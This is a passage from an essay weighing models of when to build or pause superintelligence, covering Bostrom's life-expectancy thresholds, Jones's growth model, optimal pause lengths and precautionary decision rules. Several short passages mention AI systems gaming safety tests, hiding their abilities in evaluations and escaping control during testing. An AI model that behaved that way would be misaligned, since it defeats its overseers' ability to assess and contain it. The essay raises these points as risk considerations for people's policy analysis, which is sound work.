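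One reader on LessWrong objected that the surgery analogy leaves the decision to a social planner instead of the patient. Bostrom answered that someone can work out the consequences of an operation without claiming the right to order it.

### Would people live that long?

The 1,400-year figure comes from a calculation about death rates. In November 2026 Bostrom said on a podcast that 1,200 to 1,400 years was perhaps "a quite conservative lower bound", because superintelligence might also prevent accidents and infections. IBTimes UK's *Former Oxford Philosopher Nick Bostrom Says AI Superintelligence Could Extend Human Lifespans* pointed out that neither the interview nor the paper offers clinical evidence that such lifespans are possible.

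Doubt about longevity lowers the threshold less than one might expect. Suppose a safe superintelligence has only a 10% chance of bringing 1,400 years of life, and that otherwise people would live no longer than they do now. The average after a successful launch is then 176 years, and the threshold is 77%. If the chance is 1%, the threshold is 25%. The arithmetic is the same if the longer lives are certain but only 10% or 1% of people get them, although that future would be much less fair. A small chance of an enormous gain can justify a large risk in any calculation based on averages, which is a good reason to distrust averages here.

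The 40-year figure is uncertain too. Several LessWrong readers complained that Bostrom treats superintelligence as almost the only way to live much longer and never estimates how likely ordinary medicine is to slow ageing in the next few decades. He does examine what would happen if death rates fell before a launch, and he agreed in the discussion that progress in longevity medicine would justify a longer wait, though he said such progress has been slow so far. If ordinary medicine gave people 700 more years, the threshold would fall from 97% to 50%.

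A halt that covers only superintelligence would leave researchers free to use weaker AI to develop drugs. Halting all advanced AI might also deprive patients of those drugs, so the danger would have to be greater to justify it.

Bostrom also treats death as the worst outcome. Some readers worried more about a future in which a few powerful people, or an AI, keep everyone else in permanent misery. If a failed launch were as bad as 1,400 good years are good, the threshold would fall to about 49%. However, Bostrom notes that a misaligned superintelligence might not kill everyone, so the tolerable chance of misalignment could be higher than the tolerable chance of extinction.

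### What extra years are worth

In the simple calculation, a life of 1,400 years is 35 times as valuable as one of 40 years. Most people don't value years that way. As Bostrom says, few would accept a coin toss that either doubled their remaining life or killed them immediately.

His later models allow for this by making each additional year worth a little less than the one before. They use a standard curve with a parameter of 0.26, a typical value in health economics. For the choice between building now and never building, this lowers the threshold only from 97% to about 93%, because the gain is so large. It does explain why someone would refuse the coin toss, since a person with these preferences would accept at most a 40% chance of death to double their remaining life.

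Impatience makes more difference. Some people care less about a year of life simply because it is far in the future, and economists represent this with a discount rate, ρ. The value of a life with a yearly death rate m is then 1/(m + ρ). At equal quality of life, the threshold becomes

x < 1 − (m₁ + ρ) / (m₀ + ρ)

With Bostrom's medium rate of 3% a year, this gives a threshold of about 44%. That matches his own results, in which people should launch at a 20% risk but never at 50% if safety never improves. If life after the launch would be twice as good, the threshold rises again to about 72%. So a reader can accept all of Bostrom's medical assumptions and still reject a 50% risk, just by caring somewhat less about the distant future.

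### More money or longer lives

In *The A.I. Dilemma*, the economist Charles Jones (2023; published in *American Economic Review: Insights* in 2024) asks how large a one-time risk of extinction people should accept for much faster economic growth. In his main example, AI raises growth in consumption per person from 2% a year to 10%. He also considers an extreme case in which AI immediately makes everyone infinitely rich.

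The result depends on how quickly extra money adds less to well-being as people get richer, which economists measure with a parameter γ (gamma). When γ is 1, each doubling of income adds the same amount to well-being, so well-being can rise without limit, but when γ is 2 or more it has a maximum. Jones values a year of life in the United States at about $250,000, six times average yearly consumption. If γ is 2, even infinite wealth would then make life only about a sixth better than it is now.

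| γ | Faster growth | Faster growth and half the death rate | Infinite income | Infinite income and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 26.9% |

Halving the death rate in the model, from 1% a year to 0.5%, raises life expectancy from 100 years to 200. This greatly raises the level of risk at which building becomes worse than never building, because longer life and the risk of extinction are, as Jones puts it, "in the same units". Another decade of healthy life keeps most of its value, whereas a tenth television is worth little to someone who already has nine.

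The median AI researcher in the AI Impacts survey put the risk of extinction or a similar disaster at 10%. If γ is 2 or 3, a 10% risk is too high to accept for wealth alone, even infinite wealth, but it is well below the threshold if AI also halves the death rate. The economic argument for taking a risk of this size therefore depends on AI lengthening lives.

Jones does not claim to know whether society should shut AI down. In a simpler version of the model, each year of using AI brings 10% growth and a small additional risk of extinction. With γ at 1 and a yearly risk of 1%, people should use the AI for 40 years, becoming 55 times richer and accepting a one-in-three chance of extinction. At a yearly risk of 2%, they should never switch it on. He admits that he made up both risk figures. Nobody can currently tell a 1% yearly risk from a 2% one, so people with γ close to 1 can't use the model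 to decide.

Readers in a LessWrong discussion, *Chad Jones paper modeling AI and x-risk vs. growth*, compared Jones's threshold to computer scientist Scott Aaronson's "Faust parameter". One objected that the model greatly overvalues options that risk extinction. Jones concedes part of this point. In his model, a 10% chance that everyone dies is as bad as the certain death of 10% of the population, because each person faces the same danger either way. Many people think extinction is worse, and he says their view could justify lower thresholds.

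### Who gains most from speed

Someone with little time left has less to lose from a failed launch. If superintelligence added 20 years to every life, a person who expected to live 5 more years would gain on average from a launch with any risk of death below 80%. For a person who expected to live another 60, the threshold would be 25%. People in poor health or poverty also have more to gain in quality of life. Out of narrow self-interest, the old, sick and poor would therefore accept more risk than people who are comfortable and secure.

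Bostrom bases a moral argument on this division. Prioritarians hold that a benefit matters more when it goes to someone who is worse off. He argues that if governments gave extra weight to the interests of the worst off, they should want superintelligence sooner than if they weighted everyone's interests equally. Poor countries have younger populations but shorter lives, and on his reading of the evidence, people there have fewer years left on average than people in rich countries.

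The argument depends on who counts as worse off. Old people are worse off measured by the years they have left, but better off measured by the years they have already lived. Bostrom rejects the second measure with an example. A 10-year-old and a 20-year-old have the same genetic condition, which will kill both of them at 30. There is only one dose of a treatment, which would let whoever receives it live to 50. The younger child does not seem to have a stronger claim to it merely because he has lived fewer years.

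Bostrom also considers the "full cup" view, that dying before about 70 is a misfortune but living far beyond it adds little. On that view, the young would risk their normal lifespan for extra years of little value, so the best launch date would be much later. He thinks people find the view plausible because old age now brings illness and loneliness, which superintelligence might cure. He cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 or over, more than two-thirds of whom would give up at most one month of a remaining year of life for excellent health. This shows that very old people value their lives, but it doesn't show how much anyone would value living past 1,000.

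Giving priority to the worst off is also a weaker reason to hurry than it appears. Many people in poor countries die of diseases that medicine can already prevent or treat, and governments could pay for that care without risking anyone's life. Hurrying would also help the poor only if the benefits of superintelligence reached them, and many existing medicines still don't reach them.

### Children, and a world that continues

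Besides a long life for themselves, most people want their children to be happy, and many want the world to go on after they die. Bostrom agrees that an old person with a beloved grandchild may prefer a later launch. But younger people may want an earlier one for the sake of their parents and grandparents, so he thinks these wishes roughly cancel out.

That reply covers only people who are already alive. In *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström says that he also cares about future generations, and that Bostrom's paper leaves such preferences out. He expects most people would find the bargain absurd if asked what risk of dying in an AI disaster in 2030 they would accept for the prospect of living to 1,000. He considers it a kind of paternalism to decide on their behalf that they really want it, and he also criticises Bostrom for ignoring consent.

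Häggström cites no survey, and the evidence on what people want is mixed. On LessWrong, one defender of Bostrom's approach argued that people spend their money, vote and have children as though they cared mostly about those already alive. He cited research by Schubert and colleagues in which participants, asked in the simplest way, did not find human extinction uniquely bad. Critics replied that governments plan for nuclear waste hundreds of years ahead, and that caring less about future people is very different from not minding whether there are any.

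Another critic tested Bostrom's model with a different bargain. In a footnote, Bostrom lets the risk stand for the share of humanity that a launch is expected to kill. A launch that certainly killed 97% of people and gave the other 3% very long lives would then score the same as a launch with a 97% chance of killing everyone. Almost everybody would call the first launch monstrous, but it leaves survivors who could have children, so anyone who cares even slightly about future people should consider the second worse.

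Bostrom replied that deliberately killing a random part of the population differs morally from allowing technology to progress, even if the numbers match. He added that some people object to unequal results as well as unequal chances. Both distinctions are reasonable, but the model includes neither, so life expectancy alone cannot determine how much risk is acceptable.

He makes the same point about his best-known number, 97%. He wrote that the model shows only that a launch would raise life expectancy at risks up to that level under the stated assumptions, and that calling such a risk "acceptable" would be highly misleading. He also says in the paper that its analysis does not by itself support any particular policy. But he writes in the abstract that "even high catastrophe probabilities are often worth accepting", although that refers to his more detailed models. In the introduction he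 writes that it "becomes clear" that building superintelligence reasonably soon would raise life expectancy, while in the LessWrong version he writes "plausible".

Häggström accuses Bostrom of setting up a "motte-and-bailey", which means advancing a bold claim and retreating to a modest one when challenged. The charge is hard to prove, since Bostrom states the paper's limits openly and includes the phrase "existing people" in its title. But Häggström was right to worry about how others would read it. Exame's *‘Todos morrem mesmo’* (2026), an article in the Brazilian business press, reported that building superintelligence could be rational at an extinction risk of up to 97%. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, summarised the paper in his newsletter under a headline that gave its message as "we should go for it" (Clark (2026), in *Import AI 445*).

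Bostrom said in the LessWrong discussion that he does not think the person-affecting view is right, all things considered. He considers it one part of a more plausible position, and thinks philosophers should work out what each part implies. That is a fair defence of the paper as philosophy, but a government using it as advice would still have to weigh the considerations it leaves out.

### People who do not exist yet

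In an interview for Wired, the journalist Steven Levy raised the main omission in Bostrom's paper. If AI kills everyone, Levy said, nobody else will ever be born, which makes extinction very different from the ordinary deaths of everyone now alive. According to Futurism's *Man Behind Simulation Hypothesis Warns That Extinction of Humanity Is a Risk*, Bostrom replied that this had greatly concerned him too, but that his paper is about what would be best for the people who exist now.

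On the impersonal view, the rule for choosing between now and never has the same form as before. Let V be the value of the whole future if people build superintelligence safely, and F its value if they never build it. Building now is better than never building when

x < 1 − F / V

If people could flourish almost as well and for as long without superintelligence, F is close to V and the threshold is close to zero. If another disaster would probably destroy a civilisation without superintelligence, or if its people would live much worse lives, F may be a small fraction of V and the threshold high. The impersonal view therefore does not always give a low threshold when the only alternative is never building it.

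Counting future people lowers the tolerable risk mainly because people might be able to build later. Bostrom argued in 2003 that, on this view, even a very long delay can be best if it makes extinction less likely. If humanity could last another million years, a century of delay would use up one ten-thousandth of that time, so it would be worth accepting even if it reduced the risk of extinction by much less than one percentage point. On the person-affecting view, the same delay would be a disaster, since nearly everyone now alive would die during it.

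People who agree about the danger can therefore reach different decisions, depending on which of the two views they hold. In *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, Binder (2021) was surprised by how easily a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity. But he warned that for people who care mainly about their own survival, it would be rational to accept even more risk. For the same reason, he doubted that spreading safety techniques would always make extinction less likely. Suppose a new technique cuts the risk of a launch from 60% to 30%. A selfish developer who would have waited at 60% might now go ahead, even though 30% is much too high a risk for the sake of everyone who comes later.

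Jones found a case in which giving more weight to future people does not call for more caution. If AI brings infinite wealth but does not lengthen lives, his threshold for acceptable risk falls towards zero as future people count for more. If AI also halves the death rate, the threshold rises above 90%, because every later generation would live longer too. But he assumes that only launching now can bring this benefit. If a later, safer launch could also bring it, future generations would lose little by waiting.

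A permanent ban would give up those benefits. If the future with safe superintelligence is worth ten times the future without it, never building has the same expected value as a launch with a 90% chance of extinction. Bostrom notes that even Yudkowsky and Soares seem to want superintelligence eventually, after a long delay and perhaps with the help of genetically enhanced researchers.

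## When waiting is worth its cost

If even Yudkowsky and Soares want superintelligence eventually, much of the disagreement is about when to build it. The 97% threshold comes from comparing building now with never building, but most supporters of a pause have in mind building later, when it is safer. Waiting is worthwhile if the danger falls fast enough to make up for what people lose in the meantime. The decision therefore depends as much on how fast further safety work lowers the probability that building ends in catastrophe as on the probability itself.

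### How long existing people should wait

Suppose a launch today has a probability P₀ of killing everyone, and safety work lowers that risk at a constant rate k. After t years the risk is

P(t) = P₀ e^(−kt)

At k = 10% a year, it halves about every seven years.

On the person-affecting view, waiting is costly because people die at a yearly rate m₀ before the launch, compared with m₁ after a successful one. Consider putting off the launch by another year. A share m₀ of people die in that year, and each of them loses a chance 1 − P of living another 1/m₁ years. In return, the risk falls by kP, which gives the survivors a better chance of those 1/m₁ years, and they also live through the year itself. The gain equals the loss when

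kP / m₁ + 1 = m₀(1 − P) / m₁

Solving for P gives the level of risk at which people should stop waiting and launch:

P* = (m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + k)

Bostrom sets m₀ at 1/40 and m₁ at 1/1,400. If the risk starts at 50% and k is 10% a year, the target is about 19%, which takes about nine years to reach. A person's chance of surviving both the wait and the launch rises from 50% to about 64%. If k is only 1%, the target is about 69%. The 50% risk is already below that, so launching at once is best. If k is zero, the threshold is again 97%.

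These figures are illustrative arithmetic, but Bostrom derives the same rule in an appendix to his paper and gets 9.4 years for the first case. His results for other cases include:

| Yearly fall in risk | Starting risk 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Launch at once | Launch at once | Launch at once | Launch at once | Never launch |
| 1% | Launch at once | Launch at once | Launch at once | 14.3 years | 35.5 years |
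| 10% | Launch at once | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years | 15.9 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years | 4.9 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years | 2.0 years |

(One entry in his full table looks like a misprint. For a 95% risk falling by 1% a year it gives 14.3 years, but his formula gives about 31.)

The longest waits are justified when safety progress is slow but steady. If progress is fast, the work is soon done, and if there is hardly any, people die waiting for very little. On this view, a halt that brings no safety progress is worthwhile only if the risk is extreme. Supporters of a halt who accept it therefore need some reason to think the time will make AI safer, as well as evidence that AI is dangerous.

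The target doesn't depend on the starting risk. At k = 10%, someone who puts today's risk at 50% and someone who puts it at 95% should both launch when it reaches 19%, and they disagree only about whether that takes nine years or sixteen. The target also depends little on how much people would gain from a successful launch. Even if success brought infinitely long lives, the target would rise only from 19% to 20%, because most people who wait will still be alive to benefit later, at better odds. Faster safety research shortens the wait and lowers the risk at launch. If k doubled to 20%, the wait for someone starting at 50% would fall from about nine and a half years to under eight, and the risk at launch would fall from 19% to 11%.

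### How far to trust the answer

Bostrom repeats the calculation with other assumptions about what people value. For a 50% starting risk, the best wait changes as follows:

| Assumption | Risk falls 1% a year | 10% a year | 50% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every year of life counts equally | Launch at once | 9.4 years | 3.9 years |
| People discount the future by 3% a year | 29.1 years | 11.3 years | 3.9 years |
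| The same, and life after launch is twice as good | Launch at once | 6.7 years | 3.2 years |
| The same, and extra years add less and less | 4.4 years | 8.4 years | 3.6 years |

These choices hardly affect the best launch date when safety improves quickly, but if it improves slowly, a modest change in how people value the future can move that date from now to almost three decades away.

Nobody has measured how fast safety improves. Amodei's estimate that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk implies rapid progress. If two years halved the risk, k would be about 35% a year. Yudkowsky's estimate of thirty years or more implies slower progress, since a fall from 99% to 5% over thirty years gives a k of about 10% a year. Neither of them expresses his estimate as an annual rate. The experiments in which AI agents reduced ten kinds of misbehaviour are encouraging, but they tracked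 scores on known failures, and nobody knows how such scores relate to the chance of catastrophe.

The model also exaggerates how many people would die during a short wait. Bostrom's constant death rate of one in 40 would mean about 200 million deaths next year among the world's roughly 8 billion people. The real number is 62 million, or under 0.8% of the population, because most people are fairly young and their risk of death comes mainly in old age.

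At a death rate of 0.75%, the target for k = 10% falls from 19% to about 6%, and the wait from a 50% starting risk grows from nine years to about twenty. For k = 1%, the target falls from 69% to 39%, so a 50% risk would no longer justify launching at once. These figures overstate the change somewhat, because the death rate among people alive today will rise as they age. Still, a realistic pattern of deaths makes the person-affecting view noticeably more favourable to a pause than Bostrom's tables suggest.

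### How long to wait for future people

The impersonal view gives much longer waits. If nearly all the value at stake lies in the distant future, what matters is the chance that humanity gets there. Ordinary deaths during the wait then count for little, and the main cost of waiting is the background hazard of extinction from other causes, such as nuclear war or an engineered pandemic. If this hazard is h a year, the chance of surviving until a launch and then launching safely is

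e^(−ht) × (1 − P₀ e^(−kt))

The chance is greatest when people launch at a risk of

P* = h / (h + k)

With h = 0.1% and k = 10%, the target is about 1%. Starting from 50%, the wait is about 39 years, and it raises the chance of a good long-term future from 50% to about 95%. These figures are again illustrative, but the reasoning matches Binder's 2021 model. As Bostrom summarises that model, the best time to launch is when the proportional rate of safety improvement has fallen to the level of the background hazard. The same reasoning helps explain Bostrom's 2003 claim about very long delays, because when h is small compared with k, people lose little by waiting until the risk is almost gone.

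At a 50% risk falling by 10% a year, the person-affecting and impersonal views both imply waiting, though for different lengths of time. They conflict more at lower risks. At the 10% risk that the median AI researcher gave, the simple person-affecting rule is to launch at once, or after four or five years with a realistic death rate, while the impersonal rule is to wait about 23 years.

The impersonal answer depends heavily on h, which is as hard to estimate as the risk from AI. At h = 1% a year, the target rises to about 9% and the wait when starting from a 50% risk falls to 17 years. People who think civilisation is already in great danger therefore have a reason to hurry, if superintelligence would reduce that danger. A halt could also change h, for instance by leaving the world exposed for longer to misuse of existing AI.

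*Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2025) distinguishes state risk, which lasts as long as the world stays in a dangerous condition, from transition risk, which comes from the step to a new technology. If all the danger were state risk, moving quickly through the dangerous period could be safer overall, even if it temporarily raised the risk. Aschenbrenner made a similar case for faster growth in 2020. This argument is weaker for superintelligence, because much of the danger lies in the transition itself, and rushing it may make it more dangerous.

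As long as h is above zero, the target is too, so the best plan in this model is always to launch eventually. That supports a long pause over a permanent ban, but the model assumes that safety work can keep lowering the risk indefinitely and that only a future with superintelligence has value. Someone who thinks people could flourish for millions of years without it would reject the second assumption. And if the risk stopped falling at 10%, waiting longer would help only if people learned something new.

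### Waiting in order to learn

We have assumed so far that the risk falls on a known schedule. In reality, people don't know how dangerous a launch would be, and they might learn more by waiting. Option value is the gain from keeping a choice open until more is known. In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, showed that this gain is an extra reason to put off a step that can't be undone, such as building on wilderness.

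Suppose there are two equally likely worlds. In one, building superintelligence has an 80% chance of ending in disaster, and in the other it has a 5% chance. Success is worth 1 and disaster 0. Building now has a 57.5% chance of success, so its expected value is 0.575. People could instead wait for a perfect test that reveals which world they live in, then build only in the safer one. How much waiting is worth depends on the value assigned to never building.

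| Plan | If never building is worth 0.6 | If never building is worth 0.03 |
|---|---|---|
| Build now | 0.575 | 0.575 |
| Never build | 0.6 | 0.03 |
| Wait for the test, then build only in the safer world | 0.775 | 0.49 |

The middle column describes someone who thinks life without superintelligence is fairly good. For that person, the test adds 0.175, the difference between 0.775 and the value of the best plan without it, so waiting is worthwhile if it loses less than that. The last column is close to Bostrom's simplest case, since 40 years is about 3% of 1,400. Here, building is better than giving up even in the dangerous world, because a 20% chance of success is worth more than 0.03. Someone with this view would build whatever the test showed, so waiting for the result only loses value.

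Information helps only if it could change the choice. In this example, it could do that only if never building is worth between 0.2 and 0.95. So two people can agree that a few years of research would settle how dangerous superintelligence is, and still disagree about whether the answer is worth waiting for.

The second person might still gain from waiting if people could also use the time for repairs. If those who learned they were in the dangerous world could cut its risk from 80% to 30% before building, the plan would be worth 0.825, minus whatever is lost through the delay. Learning also helps safety progress, because a test shows where repairs are needed.

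The uncertainty in premise 2 of the prior case can also support waiting when combined with option value, though not alone. If both worlds had a 42.5% risk, building now would still be worth 0.575, but the test would reveal nothing. Spreading the risks to 80% and 5% leaves the average unchanged and makes waiting more valuable. Tewari (2026), in *Pilot Early, Commit Late*, proves a similar result for companies deciding when to adopt AI. Greater uncertainty about future models can raise the value of waiting or of running a small trial, while the value of committing immediately stays the same. So uncertainty can be a reason to wait without being evidence of danger, but only if waiting will reduce it.

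Tewari also notes, from earlier research on business strategy, that a delay counts as a real option only if it comes with a credible right to act later, a limited loss and a meaningful decision at the end. A halt might lack any of these. If nobody can lift it, there is no later decision. If a rival can launch first, waiting doesn't keep the choice open. Tan's *The Suicide Region* models the race between the United States and China as a case in which competition overrides the usual reasons for delay. The loss might not be limited either, because a dangerous enough AI system could do lasting harm during a test, whereas a company whose trial fails loses only what it spent on the trial.

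Real tests will also sometimes be wrong. If the test in the example were right 80% of the time, the plan would be worth 0.70 to the person in the middle column instead of 0.775, so the information would be worth 0.10. If a dangerous system could recognise the test and behave well until it was over, the test would produce a pass in both worlds and be worth nothing. This is a practical worry because GPT-6 Astra could already hide its abilities in evaluations when told to.

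### A short pause near the end

Bostrom argues that the best time to pause is after developers have a system capable of artificial general intelligence but before they fully scale it up or release it widely. Until then, researchers have to study weaker systems and guess which lessons will carry over. Once they have that system, they can examine it directly, run it under tight restrictions and perhaps use it to speed up safety work. He expects a burst of rapid progress on safety, which then slows as researchers run out of easy problems.

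His multiphase model quantifies this idea with eight scenarios. The table below shows the stages after AGI becomes available in four of them, and its last column is calculated from his assumptions. In the other four, progress during the five-year stage is 10% a year instead of 5%.

| Stage | Length | Yearly fall in risk | A 50% risk falls to |
|---|---|---|---|
| First burst | 0.3 years | 70% | 35% |
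| Fast progress | 1 year | 25% | 26% |
| Moderate progress | 5 years | 5% | 20% |
| Slow progress | No end | 2% | Lower, but very gradually |

If AGI is available immediately and progress follows the table, the best pause is about four months at a starting risk of 5%, 1.3 years at 20% or 50%, and 6.3 years at 80% or more. The first 1.3 years of the pause cut the risk by nearly half. An earlier halt, with safety improving by 5% a year, would have to last almost 13 years for the same reduction.

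Bostrom then lets people choose how quickly to reach AGI as well. In one example, AGI is five years away by default and safety improves by 5% a year until then. At a starting risk of 20% or 50%, the best plan is to reach AGI immediately, if that were possible, and then pause for 1.3 years. At 95%, the best plan is to take the full five years and then pause for another five. He sums up his advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". For moderate risks, the model supports a pause after reaching AGI but counts against a halt now.

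The best length for a pause depends on whether the world becomes safer or more dangerous while people wait. If ordinary medicine cut the death rate to one in 1,400 when AGI arrived, the best pause at a 50% risk would grow from 1.3 years to 6.3, or to almost 15 if people discounted the future by 1.5% a year instead of 3%. If the death rate doubled, perhaps because near-AGI systems had spread biological weapons, the best pause at a 20% risk would shrink from 1.3 years to less than seven months. Bostrom thinks a sudden change for the worse is more likely than a sudden improvement, because new medicines need long trials and reach most people slowly.

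### What safety tests add

In another version of the model, the starting risk is unknown. It is equally likely to be 1%, 5%, 20%, 50%, 80%, 95% or 99%. Researchers run a new test whenever safety work has cut the risk by another fifth. The chance of failing equals the system's current risk, so a system with a 20% risk passes four times out of five. As Bostrom says, such tests are better at separating "clearly terrible" from "not obviously terrible" than at distinguishing a 10% risk from a 20% one.

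People now launch early if the system keeps passing tests and hold back if it keeps failing, instead of fixing a launch date in advance. With AGI available immediately and the same stages as before, this raises the average wait from 3.9 years to 5.1 and lowers the average risk at launch from 22.9% to 20.6%. In another scenario, with faster progress in the five-year stage, tests shorten the wait by about two years and slightly raise the risk, because people are less cautious with systems that pass.

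The gain in expected value is small, at most 3.6% in any of the eight scenarios, partly because researchers in the model run so few tests. On the schedule in the table above, they would run only about four in the first six years. Better tests would increase the gain, and researchers might also learn from a failed test what to fix, a benefit the model leaves out. But the model also assumes, unrealistically, that a dangerous system never tries to pass the tests.

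### Which assumptions make the pause short

Bostrom's late pauses are short largely because he assumes that the period of rapid progress will be short. In his main table for the multiphase model, a pause is best in 44 of the 56 cases, and 32 of those pauses end exactly when one of the assumed stages ends, after 0.3, 1.3 or 6.3 years. He gives sensible reasons for expecting progress to come early and then slow down, but no data for the stage lengths or rates of progress. If the fast stage lasted five years instead of one, a pause of several years would often be best in the model.

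A short pause also doesn't make the launch safe. At a 50% starting risk, the best plan in the first scenario is to launch with a 26% chance of killing everyone. This plan is best in the model because further progress is slow, people discount the future by 3% a year, and those not yet born don't count. The case for a late pause can also justify a long one. On the impersonal view, with the same stages and a background hazard of 0.1% a year, the best pause would last almost 80 years, and the risk at launch would be about 5%.

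The model also assumes that nothing can go wrong before launch. Bostrom's systems stay safely in the laboratory while researchers study them, but the Hugging Face break-in happened during testing. Suppose a late pause would cut the risk of a launch from 20% to 14%. If the system had a 7% chance of escaping control during the pause, the pause would not improve safety overall. An earlier halt avoids this problem because researchers would work with systems that are easier to contain.

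Developers would also have to recognise when to stop. Amodei has said that everyone would know if AI systems with the abilities of a "country of geniuses" existed. Häggström objects that a misaligned system might understand its situation well enough to hide how intelligent it was. Capabilities could pass through the useful range in a few weeks, particularly if AI systems were doing most of the research. A plan to race to AGI and then stop leaves little room for error, whereas people who stop too early lose time but can still change their minds.

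The case for an early halt is weaker if researchers can't learn much until they have more capable systems, because a halt at today's level would then use up years and goodwill for little safety. Small changes to a model can also reverse its result on pausing. Houlden extended Jones's growth model to allow for a pause spent on safety work, and reported in August 2025 that a coding error had made it settle on locally best answers, which beat slightly longer or shorter pauses but not necessarily much longer ones. With the error fixed, pausing was best in some of the model's cases. The benefit of a long pause is easy to miss when progress comes in bursts, because a month's delay may look useless even where a delay of several years would be worthwhile.

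## Choosing when no probability can be given

Every model of how long to wait starts from a probability of catastrophe, and some defenders of the prior case think nobody can honestly supply one. According to Druzin and colleagues, most of the experts who warn about extinction claim only that the risk is unclear and so can't be dismissed, not that extinction is likely. Sunstein, in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, doubts that anyone has a basis for saying whether the chance that AI will produce horrific harm within 50 years is 10%, 20%, 40% or 60%.

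Narayanan and Kapoor argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that estimates of existential risk from AI are speculation presented as measurement. Opponents of a halt can use this argument, but if it is right, neither side can justify its position by calling the risk high or low. People still have to choose whether to halt, so they need a rule that works without probabilities.

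### Three rules on one table

In a decision under ignorance, people know the possible outcomes but not how likely each one is. They can first discard any option that is never better than some other option and is worse in at least one case. Dominitz and Manski (2025) note in *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* that nearly all researchers accept this step, but that no rule for choosing among the remaining options is best overall.

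The table below is an illustration with invented payoffs and comes from no published source.

| Option | AI would be safe | AI would not be safe | Worst payoff | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Build | 100 | −100 | −100 | 100 |
| Halt | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 |

Maximin means picking the option with the best worst case. The worst case is −100 for building AI and 0 for halting, so maximin favours a halt, and would still do so if safe AI were worth a million.

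Regret is the difference between an option's value and the value of the best option in the same circumstances. Building unsafe AI has a regret of 100, because its value is −100 and the value of halting is 0. Halting when AI would have been safe also has a regret of 100. The minimax regret rule selects the option whose largest possible regret is smallest, so building and halting tie. If safe AI were worth 150, the largest regret from halting would rise to 150, and the rule would select building.

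Giving both cases equal weight also produces a tie, because each option averages 0. With two options and two cases, minimax regret and equal weights always agree. Someone who adopts minimax regret here to avoid naming a probability therefore acts as if AI had an even chance of being safe. The two rules can differ when there are more cases. Dividing the safe future into nine kinds would raise the equal-weight average for building from 0 to 80, but would not change the largest regrets.

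Minimax regret also tends to favour compromises. Suppose a slower pace of development has a value of 30 if AI is safe and −40 if it isn't. Its largest regret is 70, so it ranks above both building and halting under this rule, even though its equal-weight average is −5. Maximin still favours halting.

*Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) points out that people sometimes confuse maximin with minimax regret, though the two lead to the same choice only in special cases. Which one counts as precaution is disputed. Chisholm and Clarke defended minimax regret because it gives some weight to forgone benefits, while Hansson replied that precaution means avoiding the worst case (*Precautionary Principles*, Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy). An opponent of a halt will prefer Chisholm and Clarke's version because it counts a forgone cure as a regret.

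*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) applies minimax regret to AI in more detail. It considers 13 ways the technology might work, without assigning them probabilities. A regulator looks for the rule on computing power that keeps the chance of catastrophe as close as possible to what a fully informed regulator could have achieved. Every rule must meet a budget and a 12-month deadline, so an open-ended halt is never an option. The regulator still needs to know how likely catastrophe would be under each possibility, even without knowing how likely each possibility is.

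### When a halt has a catastrophe of its own

Maximin favours the halt in the first table only because nothing terrible can happen during it. Suppose instead that an engineered pandemic might kill everyone during the halt, and that a safe superintelligence would have prevented it. The payoffs are again invented.

| Option | AI safe, no pandemic | AI safe, pandemic threatens | AI unsafe, no pandemic | AI unsafe, pandemic threatens | Worst payoff | Largest regret |
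|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Build | 100 | 100 | −100 | −100 | −100 | 100 |
| Halt | 0 | −100 | 0 | −100 | −100 | 200 |

The worst payoff is now −100 either way, so maximin no longer favours either option. Maximin ignores probability, so the options would still tie if the pandemic had a one-in-a-million chance and unsafe AI a 50% chance. Minimax regret now favours building. If safe superintelligence could not stop the pandemic, the options would tie under both rules.

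The answer under maximin therefore depends on which disasters the analyst lists. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) examines the treaty that Yudkowsky and Soares want governments to sign. The paper lists human extinction as the consequence of wrongly refusing to sign, and forgone benefits and the danger of falling behind countries that don't comply as the consequences of wrongly halting. Maximin favours signing given that list, but it would no longer do so if the list included even one credible way for everyone to die during a halt.

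Supporters of a halt could answer that the most important outcomes are those nobody has thought of. *Decision Theory with Degree of Membership in the State Space* (2026) takes up an argument by the economists Grant and Quiggin, who compare a well-understood option with one that depends heavily on "unknown unknowns". If most surprises are unpleasant, an analysis of the known risks will make the poorly understood option look better than it is. The well-understood option is the better choice if the allowance for surprises is larger than the other option's lead on the known outcomes. Superintelligence is plainly the less familiar option, but a worldwide halt lasting decades would also be new, and Cowen's history of printing and fossil fuels is an argument that surprises from technology have mostly been good.

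### Gardiner's conditions

Few philosophers defend maximin as a general rule. The Internet Encyclopedia gives an example in which one option yields 7 or 6 and the other yields 15 or 5. Maximin selects the first option, giving up a possible gain of 8 to avoid a possible loss of 1.

In 2006 the philosopher Stephen Gardiner proposed using maximin as a precautionary rule only under certain conditions, adapted from John Rawls's theory of justice. People must have no reliable probabilities, they must care little about gains above the minimum that the cautious option guarantees, and the options they reject must have unacceptable outcomes. Gardiner adds that the threats must be realistic. In his example, one option brings either $100 or a bullet, and the other brings either $50 or a slap on the wrist. Someone with no idea of the odds would be foolhardy to risk being shot for an extra $50.

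AI comes close to meeting the condition that no probability can be given. Experts' estimates of the risk are far apart, and Hinton says nobody knows how to estimate it. But wide disagreement doesn't mean that nothing is known about the risk. Sunstein thinks regulators rarely face pure uncertainty and can usually at least put bounds on a probability.

Optimists object most strongly to the condition that people have little to gain. Sunstein writes that eliminating the worst cases from AI would also mean losing "extraordinary gains in terms of money, health, safety and more". Bostrom's 1,400-year lives are the extreme example. The condition can hold in Jones's model if AI brings only money, but not if it also lengthens lives. A pause comes closer to meeting the condition than a ban because it only delays the gains, but a patient who dies during the pause loses them completely.

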